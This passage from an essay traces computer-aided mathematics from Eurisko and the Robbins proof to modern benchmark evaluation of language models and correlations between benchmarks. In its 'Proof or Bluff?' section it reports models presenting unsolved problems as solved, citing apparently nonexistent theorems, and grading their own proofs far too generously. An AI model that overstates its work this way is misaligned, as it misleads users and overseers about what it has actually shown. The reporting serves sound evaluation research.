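Lenat got around this problem in his next program, Eurisko, by redesigning the notation so that small changes were meaningful again. Each heuristic was now a set of entries in dozens of slots, for its conditions, its actions and so on, instead of a block of code, and changing one entry usually gave a sensible new rule.

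Eurisko reached well beyond mathematics. Lenat applied it to eight areas, including chip design, biological evolution and a naval fleet game called Traveller. The journalist George Johnson reports that it easily won the 1981 Traveller tournament with a fleet designed on principles it had discovered, with some help from Lenat. This is better evidence of generality than anything AM did. Still, a person first had to describe each area in suitable terms. The more ambitious hope of letting the program improve its own control code failed because its changes always introduced bugs.

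Even the explanation from Lisp is less certain than it sounds. In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) counted three successive explanations for AM's successes and failures. The first was based on AM's heuristics and the second on its representation. In the third, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that such programs fail because they lack the vast store of knowledge that people share. Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of the three properly.

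Dietterich guessed that AM's ways of making new concepts led to so many interesting ones that even a blind search would have found plenty. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already used brute force to rediscover a string of AM's concepts, from addition to logarithms, without changing the code inside the starting concepts. Those rediscoveries cover only part of what AM found. But if Dietterich was right, AM hardly needed the heuristics that Lenat had thought universal, and its record is even weaker evidence of general reasoning.

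### A famous proof and a former test of intelligence

In the same year as Lenat's thesis, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois used a computer to prove a famous theorem. It states that four colours are enough for any map on a plane if countries with a common border must have different colours. People had been trying to prove this since the 1850s.

Appel and Haken started by supposing that some maps need five colours, and considered one with as few countries as possible. They listed patterns, at least one of which must appear in any such map, and then had to show that none of the patterns can occur in it. A country with exactly three neighbours is an easy case. Without that country, the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for the rest. The three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the missing country, so the map did not need five. Larger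 patterns require far more checking, which was done by computer.

Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* counts 1,476 cases, while Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) refers to more than 4,000 graphs. People had devised the strategy and specified what to check. The journal's editors required an independent program to confirm the result, and there was serious discussion about whether such a calculation qualified as a proof.

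Few people took the program's success as a sign that the machine could reason, and they were right not to. A program that works through a supplied list will succeed whether or not anyone knows how to build a machine with general reasoning, so its success is almost no evidence that anyone does (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

Symbolic integration went from a test of intelligence to a routine calculation. Slagle's program SAINT used rules of thumb to choose substitutions that might help. In 1969 Robert Risch published a procedure that replaces much of this guesswork with algebra. It builds on a nineteenth-century theorem by Joseph Liouville that limits the form an answer can take.

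Take the integral of xeˣ. If it has a formula in terms of familiar functions, the formula must be p(x)eˣ plus a constant, where p is a polynomial. The derivative of p(x)eˣ is (p′ + p)eˣ, so p has to satisfy

p′ + p = x

and p = x − 1 does. The integral is therefore (x − 1)eˣ plus a constant.

For e^(x²) the same reasoning gives

p′ + 2xp = 1

This equation has no solution. If p is a polynomial of degree n, then 2xp has degree n + 1 and p′ has a lower degree, so the left-hand side has degree n + 1 and cannot equal 1. No formula in familiar functions exists, and a student could not discover this by trying substitutions.

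Computer algebra systems such as Macsyma, which MIT began developing in 1968, and later Maple and Mathematica turned this sort of mathematics into software. They combine parts of Risch's procedure with other methods, and can also factor polynomials and solve equations. They handle a much wider range of mathematics than SAINT did. But they can't work on a question until someone has written it as a formula, and nobody expects them to give sound advice on non-mathematical matters such as a lease.

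### The Robbins problem

In 1996 a computer did find a proof that had eluded good mathematicians. The problem concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to yield all the others. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, and the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

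In ordinary logic this is easy to confirm, because the left-hand side means "x or y, and also x or not y", which is true exactly when x is true. The hard part was proving that every system obeying the three rules also obeys the other laws of Boolean algebra. Neither Robbins nor the logician Alfred Tarski, who gave the problem to students, could prove this.

Steve Winker brought the problem to Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in 1979. According to Obermiller's (1997) profile of the Argonne mathematician Larry Wos, Wos suggested looking for extra assumptions that would make the conjecture true. When Winker asked what he would learn from that as a mathematician, Wos replied that he would learn nothing, but a gambler would learn a lot.

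The gamble paid off. As McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts, Winker proved by hand, using insights from computer searches, that it is enough to find two elements C and D for which

n(C + D) = n(C)

William McCune's program EQP, short for "equational prover", started by assuming the opposite, that n(x + y) never equals n(x), and looked for a contradiction. At each step it matched one equation against part of another and replaced that part. From n(n(a)) = a and b + n(n(a)) = c, for example, it could derive b + a = c. The proof was complete when EQP derived an equation that contradicted the assumption.

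Such a search quickly fills up with useless equations. EQP had the rules about order and grouping built in, so it did not have to keep every rearrangement of the same sum. But Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, notes that two sums of n terms can then match in up to n! ways, which is more than 3.6 million for ten terms. EQP therefore considered only some of the matches, and McCune also limited the size of the equations it kept.

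EQP's successful run took eight days. According to Dean and Naibo, it followed weeks of failed runs with other settings, and EQP tried 2,612,977 rewritings and generated 49,548 equations to find a 13-line proof. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes McCune's account that the proof took more than "pushing a button". Over many attempts, a person had to study what EQP produced and choose new settings for the next one.

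*The New York Times* put the story on its front page on 10 December 1996 under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". Gina Kolata wrote that some people saw a machine mimicking "the flashes of logical insight or even genius" of the best human minds. Five years earlier, the newspaper had published a less enthusiastic article, Kolata (1991), *Computers Still Can't Do Beautiful Mathematics*.

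The group at Argonne National Laboratory was pleased but published *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, which pointed out that many earlier computer proofs had also been difficult and that the theorem had no known practical applications. An online post from the day of the story, Burkhead (1996), *breakthrough in AI*, gave a fairly balanced assessment. Burkhead called the proof a long-awaited breakthrough but noted that people had supplied the conjecture and that Boolean algebra is very different from complex analysis.

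The phrase "reasoning power" came from Wos, who meant less by it than readers might think. He told Obermiller that a machine like HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would not arrive soon, and that recognising speech or expressing emotion had little to do with his field. He expected automated reasoning to spread far beyond mathematics, and it was already being used to design circuits and check programs. He bet that it would soon deliver far more than the rest of AI because it did not try to imitate the mind.

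Theorem provers fell far short of general reasoning. They became valuable for checking chips and software, where engineers can state exactly what a design must do, but in the early 2000s Beeson still put the number of theorems first proved by a computer at under 100. The general-purpose models of the 2020s came from training on text, a method that owes very little to the theorem prover EQP.

### What people had already done

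Dean and Naibo emphasise that EQP's search made no use of the meaning of the equations, and it could have worked on equations from any branch of algebra, not just Boolean algebra. It was narrow because someone had to turn a question into equations and find an intermediate goal that it could reach.

A good intermediate goal can greatly shorten a search. In the last section's table, a search with three choices per step took nine years for 24 steps but only nine minutes for 12. If a person supplies the halfway point of a 24-step proof, the machine has only two 12-step searches to do, which take 18 minutes in total. The machine gets credit for the whole proof, even though a person made the choice that saved almost all of the nine years. Winker's result helped with the Robbins proof in this way, though it did not divide the proof so neatly.

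A 2016 proof that Dean and Naibo describe involved the same division of labour. Marijn Heule and colleagues asked whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no trio satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. People translated this into pure logic. For 3, 4 and 5, one condition says that at least one of the three is red, and another that at least one is blue. A program then found a colouring that works up to 7,824 and produced a 200-terabyte proof that none works up to 7,825. The program was quite general in the sense that it could handle any problem in that form, but it could not have produced the translation itself.

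Success on one statement also says surprisingly little about the next, even within the same small corner of mathematics. In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Rabin discussed a theorem about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. There is a procedure that can settle every statement in this subject. But for any such procedure, and for every large enough length n, some statement of length n takes more than

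2^(2^(cn)) steps

where c is a fixed positive number. Suppose that c is 0.1. Going from 50 symbols to 60 then raises the bound from about 4 billion steps to about 18 billion billion.

Dean and Naibo use results like Rabin's to argue that open problems will stay hard for computers for the same reason that they are hard for people. They knew of no famous open problem that a computer could fairly be said to have solved, but two years later there were several. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it concerns the hardest statements of each length, and the ones mathematicians care about can be much easier. Their argument explains well why EQP's success did not extend very far, but as a forecast about all later machines it contains the same mistake Dreyfus made.

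### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to us because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we fail to notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning, he thought, impresses us because it evolved recently and we are not very good at it.

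Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse. Students struggle for months to learn integration, which a computer does in a moment. Eurisko could design a winning wargame fleet but had none of the everyday knowledge that a child picks up without lessons.

Some mathematical tasks were hard for both people and machines, though Moravec's examples can obscure this. Coming up with Appel and Haken's strategy was hard for people, and no machine of the time could have done it. Deciding which concepts are worth studying was also hard for both, and AM soon ran out of interesting ones. Moravec's evolutionary explanation doesn't help much with the differences between mathematical tasks, because calculus and research mathematics are both recent by evolutionary standards, yet machines mastered integration decades before they could settle famous open problems.

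So problems that were hard for people were not reliably hard for machines, or reliably easy for them. A reader of the front-page story in December 1996 would have learned more by asking how much of the work people had done before the program started. The Argonne group had worked on the Robbins problem on and off for 17 years before the eight-day run.

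## When does a high score on a mathematics benchmark overstate a model's reasoning?

People had to turn the Robbins problem into equations and find an intermediate goal before the theorem prover EQP could start on it. A language model can read a problem as a textbook states it, but it may have had help from training data that contains the same problem with a solution, or thousands of problems that need the same steps. To judge how well a benchmark score measures reasoning, researchers have to find out how much of the score depends on that help.

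### From sums to research problems

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to predict text, but it also learned some arithmetic. With a few solved examples in its prompt (the text a user gives a model), it got nearly all two-digit additions and 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about 9% of five-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

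Two harder benchmarks followed in 2021. OpenAI's GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model must calculate how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

MATH, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from American school competitions. In one, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model has to count the different pairs he could choose. Six pairs have different colours and one is all yellow, so the answer is seven. The best model of 2021 solved about 7% of the problems. A computer science student who didn't much like mathematics got 40% on a small sample of the problems, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 90%.

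Early in 2022, researchers at Google found that chain-of-thought prompting could raise scores without further training. The examples in the prompt include worked solutions, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. On the letter problem, it might write 3 × 2 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 52 = 624. Each result becomes part of the model's input for the next step, so it doesn't have to compute 624 all at once. The method raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM model from 18% to 57%.

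Minerva, which Google announced that June, was PaLM with extra training on scientific papers and on web pages with their formulas intact. It solved 34% of MATH problems in one attempt, and 50% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. The 50% score was well above what forecasters had expected.

OpenAI's o1 followed in September 2024. The company trained it with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and go back. It was tested on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions for strong school students, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. The first question on the 2025 exam was to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves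 b = 21 and b = 49, and the answer is 70. With one attempt per question, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 exam and o1 solved 74%.

The research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath two months later. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), more than 70 mathematicians helped write it, aiming far beyond competition level. In one published sample, the solver must find a degree-19 polynomial p for which the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. A few more conditions determine the polynomial, and the answer is p(19), or 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179, which nobody would guess by luck. Models solved less than 2% of the problems at first. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best score in September 2025 was still 24.83%, by GPT-5.

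### Problems the model has already seen

GSM8K is public, so its problems could easily end up in training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affected scores by commissioning GSM1k, a new benchmark modelled on GSM8K. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Reviewers removed those with errors or disputed answers, then cut the set further so that its answers were similar in size to GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

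Comparing a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, a newer set modeled on it, works only if the two sets are equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size. But the strongest models, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap, and some Claude models did better on the new problems.

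Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for this. The developers of the strongest models may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough that having seen the old problems no longer made a difference. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2's score was 6% lower on GSM1k, but it still solved more than half of the problems.

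Contamination was only part of the cause. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was just 0.36. A developer can inflate a score without training on the test, for instance by training on very similar problems or by building several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

The best GSM8K scores rose from 18% without written steps to over 95% by mid-2024, and a gap of at most eight points can explain very little of that rise. Scores on harder benchmarks may be more inflated. Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues rewrote MATH problems with new numbers and found signs of contamination even in leading models.

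### Familiar problems with something changed

A model can also do well on new problems by applying a learned template, a fixed series of steps that it has seen many times. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested for this by turning 100 GSM8K problems into forms with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each form 50 times and tested 25 models on the results. They also made some problems longer, as in this example about the price of a 60-minute phone call:

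1. The first 10 minutes cost $0.60 each and the rest cost $0.50. The call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31.
2. With one more clause, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes. The call now costs 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24.
3. With a second extra clause, any bill over $10 gets a 25% discount, so the caller pays $18.

Finally, GSM-Symbolic added clauses to problems that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

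The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The drops in score when names and numbers changed are weak evidence for that. A model that gets 80% right in the long run will usually score between 72 and 88 on a given set of 100 questions, so Gemma's 87 on the originals could be luck. All the models also answered the same 100 original questions, and if those happened to have convenient numbers, every model would do worse on the variants. Desi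 Ivanova and two colleagues reanalysed the results with a different statistical test and found no significant drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions but don't share them.

The extra clauses make a problem harder for anyone, so some decline is natural. The smaller models' scores fell by more than half, but the score of o1-preview, the newest of the four, fell by only two points.

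The effect of the irrelevant clauses is much harder to explain away. They add no calculation, yet every model in the table lost at least 18 points. Some of the questions are awkward. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, and mentions that the customer plans to donate some of them. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39, as some people might. The kiwi question isn't awkward in this way. Still, o1-preview scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o on the questions with irrelevant clauses, although the two were almost level on the original problems.

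Multiplication is a cleaner test of whether a model has learned a method, because the method is the same for numbers of any length. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and almost none of the larger ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

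Some of the partial successes come from shortcuts. The last digit of 347 × 582 must be 4, because 7 × 2 = 14, and a model can learn this rule without learning to multiply large numbers. Dziri and colleagues also found that when a model got a whole product right, its training data was more likely to contain the same pieces of calculation.

They added a theoretical argument that long calculations are bound to fail. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, its chance of getting through n steps without one is

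(1 − ε)ⁿ

A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and a chance of under 1% for 500. But Dziri and colleagues' argument assumes that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck, and o1's training rewarded it for finding its mistakes. When Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo tested o1 on multiplication in September 2024, it was fairly accurate up to nine digits by nine, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four by four. Dziri and colleagues were right about the models they tested, but their suggestion that the weakness might be built into this type of model was wrong.

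### Right answers with wrong arguments

In one of the multiplication experiments, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives these answers full credit. FrontierMath's enormous answers prevent lucky guesses, but a model can still reach a correct answer without sound reasoning. For example, anyone who suspects that the degree-19 polynomial in one of its problems belongs to a well-known family, the Chebyshev polynomials, can calculate p(19) without proving anything.

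Proof contests leave less room for such shortcuts. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems worth seven points each, like the IMO. Problem 5 in 2025 was to find every positive whole number k for which

(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3. Setting k to 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6, which suggests that the answer is all even numbers. That is correct, and on a final-answer benchmark it would earn full marks after a minute's work. On the USAMO, most of the credit is for proving that every even k works for every n.

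Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, began testing models on these problems within hours of their release. Each of 11 models made four attempts at every problem, and two experienced judges marked each attempt. Seven models averaged 2 points or less out of 42, though leading models were by then matching top human contestants on the AIME. On problem 5, where no model averaged more than 0.3 points, QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which had rewarded models for ending with a single answer that a program could check.

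The judges found unjustified steps, patterns from small cases presented as general facts, and, in solutions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, references to theorems that do not seem to exist. People usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented the problem as solved. The models also graded proofs poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

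Petrov and colleagues wrote that substantial advances would be necessary to close the gap, and these came within months. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 2 points and its May 2025 update scored 12.6, although people had posted solutions online by then. The IMO results followed that July, and the Putnam, a proof contest for North American undergraduates, took place in December. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86% on the Putnam, which would have put it among the top three contestants. This is unusually good evidence, because the problems were new, the model already existed, and the contest's official jury marked the proofs. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%.

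*Beyond Benchmarks* contrasts this with a best score of just under 5% a year earlier. That comparison omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released around the time of the 2025 contest and scored about 25%, but the rise is steep from either starting point.

A model that proves true statements well may still fail to notice a false one, and olympiads don't test for this because the statements they set for proof are always true. *Beyond Benchmarks* altered results from new research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it objected or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the USAMO, passed only 38% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.5, a newer model, passed 72% of the time.

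### Scores near the ceiling

By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring 97% on the AIME. At that level a benchmark can no longer separate strong models, and readers can mistake a nearly perfect score for nearly perfect mathematical ability. The same model could write formal proofs for only 17% of a set of statements from recent research papers. The test was hard, since many of the statements would have needed proofs with thousands of lines of code, but no one could have predicted the result from the AIME score.

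The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but models soon score well on that too. Epoch AI added a fourth tier to FrontierMath, with 50 problems that mathematicians designed as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that some were "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". It also reports that a Google system solved 23 of the 48 unpublished problems in Epoch AI's own test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on this tier in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version that summer, and OpenAI reports a score of 98% for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

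### What makes a score better evidence

New problems are the best way to rule out contamination, but only the first time they are used. *Beyond Benchmarks* therefore collects questions every month from the abstracts of recent papers. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of them correctly, which is hard to attribute to memorization. In June 2026 mathematicians released a second batch of First Proof, a set of research-level problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten right.

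A benchmark stays useful for longer when its answers are kept secret, provided that model developers don't have them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the original problems and solutions, but this became public only after OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI said that a verbal agreement ruled out training on this material. When Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3, it scored about 10%, though the model and settings differed from those in OpenAI's test.

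A held-out set allows a direct check of whether training on a benchmark's problems inflated a model's score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in that tier, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-out problems (25%) at least once and three of the problems OpenAI has (11%). The numbers are small, but if OpenAI had trained on its problems, the model should have solved a larger share of those than of the held-out ones.

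Grading full proofs exposes bad arguments that checking only the final answer would miss. It also requires expert judges, so most proof benchmarks have only a handful of problems. Models are getting better at grading. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks were almost the same as the human reviewers', but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66%, while the reviewers gave it 47%.

Open problems that require formal proofs combine all these advantages. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A model has to formally prove or disprove each statement in a language called Lean. Nobody can leak the solutions because nobody knows them, unless an overlooked paper contains one. A high score would be excellent evidence of mathematical reasoning, which a mathematics benchmark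 must provide before it can be evidence of general reasoning. But it would not show whether the same model could weigh a legal argument that no program can check.

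## Are models that are good at mathematics also good at other things?

Models that are good at mathematics are generally good at other things too. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, compared how models rank on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The average correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as its rank on one in the same category.

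These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tests and ignore the size of the gaps between them. Epoch AI chose them because progress on a benchmark is uneven and slows as scores approach the ceiling. If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose that five models come first to fifth in mathematics, and that in coding they come second, first, third, fifth and fourth. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five models, though, chance alone would give a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in 15 if the two orders were unrelated.

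Epoch AI's figure of 0.68 covers every combination of categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives ordinary correlations between individual tests, based on the published scores of models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 pairs of tests were positively correlated. The highest correlation, 0.96, was between GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The lowest, 0.42, was between MATH, a set of competition problems, and WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

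### One number for a model's ability

Principal component analysis estimates how many separate abilities a table of test scores reflects. With two tests, each model is a point on a chart, with its mathematics score on one axis and its coding score on the other. If the points form a long, thin cloud, a single line along its length describes most of the differences between models. A model's position along that line is its score on the first component. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining differences as possible. The method is the same with 30 tests and 30 axes.

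Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The table gives some of the largest benchmark weights on that component.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot | Coding in several languages | 0.29 |
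| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.28 |
| SimpleBench | Trick questions that people find fairly easy | 0.27 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Very hard mathematics | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 0.23 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 |

Mathematics has no special weight in Epoch AI's analysis. A mock AIME counts for about as much as a coding test, and the hardest mathematics counts for less, perhaps because most models at the time could solve hardly any of it. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the results look more consistent than they are.

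A large first component is mostly another way of describing high correlations, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Ten tests with correlations of 0.7 give 73%. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found much the same in real data, where one factor held 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. (A factor is close to a component, but the method tries to leave out variation that belongs to one test alone.)

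Epoch AI uses this common element to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. The formula at its core is

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Only differences on the scale mean anything, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

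### How the calendar inflates a correlation

Two unrelated abilities can be highly correlated if newer models are better at everything. For example, three generations of models might have base scores of 20, 30 and 40 on each of two tests, with four models in each generation, some of which score an extra point on one or both tests.

| Generation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
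| First | 20, 20 | 20, 21 | 21, 20 | 21, 21 |
| Second | 30, 30 | 30, 31 | 31, 30 | 31, 31 |
| Third | 40, 40 | 40, 41 | 41, 40 | 41, 41 |

Within a generation the correlation is 0, because a model with the extra point on one test is no more likely than the others to have it on the other test. Over all twelve models, the base scores add 66.67 to the variance of each test (a measure of spread) and the extra points add 0.25. Only the base scores move both tests together, so

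correlation = 66.67 / (66.67 + 0.25) = 0.996

The rank correlation is slightly lower, at 0.91. Both correlations would be useful for guessing whether an unfamiliar model is from the first or third generation, but not for choosing between two third-generation models.

Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between a general capability score and release date across 757 models.

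### What remains after removing date and size

Early factor studies of language models made no such correction. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 among 29 models and 27 tasks. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor among 591 models, but it correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used principal components to predict models' performance on other tasks, including work as agents.

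Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component found by such methods largely reflects a model's parameter count rather than its ability, because bigger models do better on most tests. To correct for this, Kearns predicted each model's score on 19 reasoning tasks from its size, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. Krakauer and Zhu did the same using release date instead of size.

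| Analysis | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average rank correlation, 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | 59.6% |

In all three, the common element shrinks but remains large. None of the results is precise enough to show how much of it comes from the models' release dates. Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models. Zhu had 96 model configurations, some of them the same model on different settings, and estimated a fall of 14.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a rise of 5.3 to a fall of 32.7. None of Zhu's benchmarks tests mathematics, although one covers difficult physics.

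The correction can also remove too much. If newer models really do reason better in general, subtracting the trend removes that improvement along with any coincidence. The corrected figures are right for comparing models released at about the same time, and the uncorrected ones are better for comparing this year's models with those of three years ago.

In Krakauer's corrected figures, GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MATH correlated at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond. But GSM8K correlated at only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. The kind of mathematics therefore matters, since a model that was unusually good at school arithmetic for its date was not very likely to be unusually good at advanced science.

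Krakauer goes further and argues that general ability is giving way to specialisation. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer accepts. Krakauer also argues that most correlations turn negative after the first component is removed, with an average of −0.24. But the average would be about −0.25 whether or not models were specialising. When five tests have nearly equal weights, subtracting their common part leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so the remainders must be negatively correlated on average.

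### The models that break the pattern

Epoch AI's analysis also found a second, weak component that was barely distinguishable from noise. Its largest positive weights are on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a long job by itself, such as operating a computer or doing office work. FrontierMath Tier 4 and two vision tests have negative weights. The analysis's title calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

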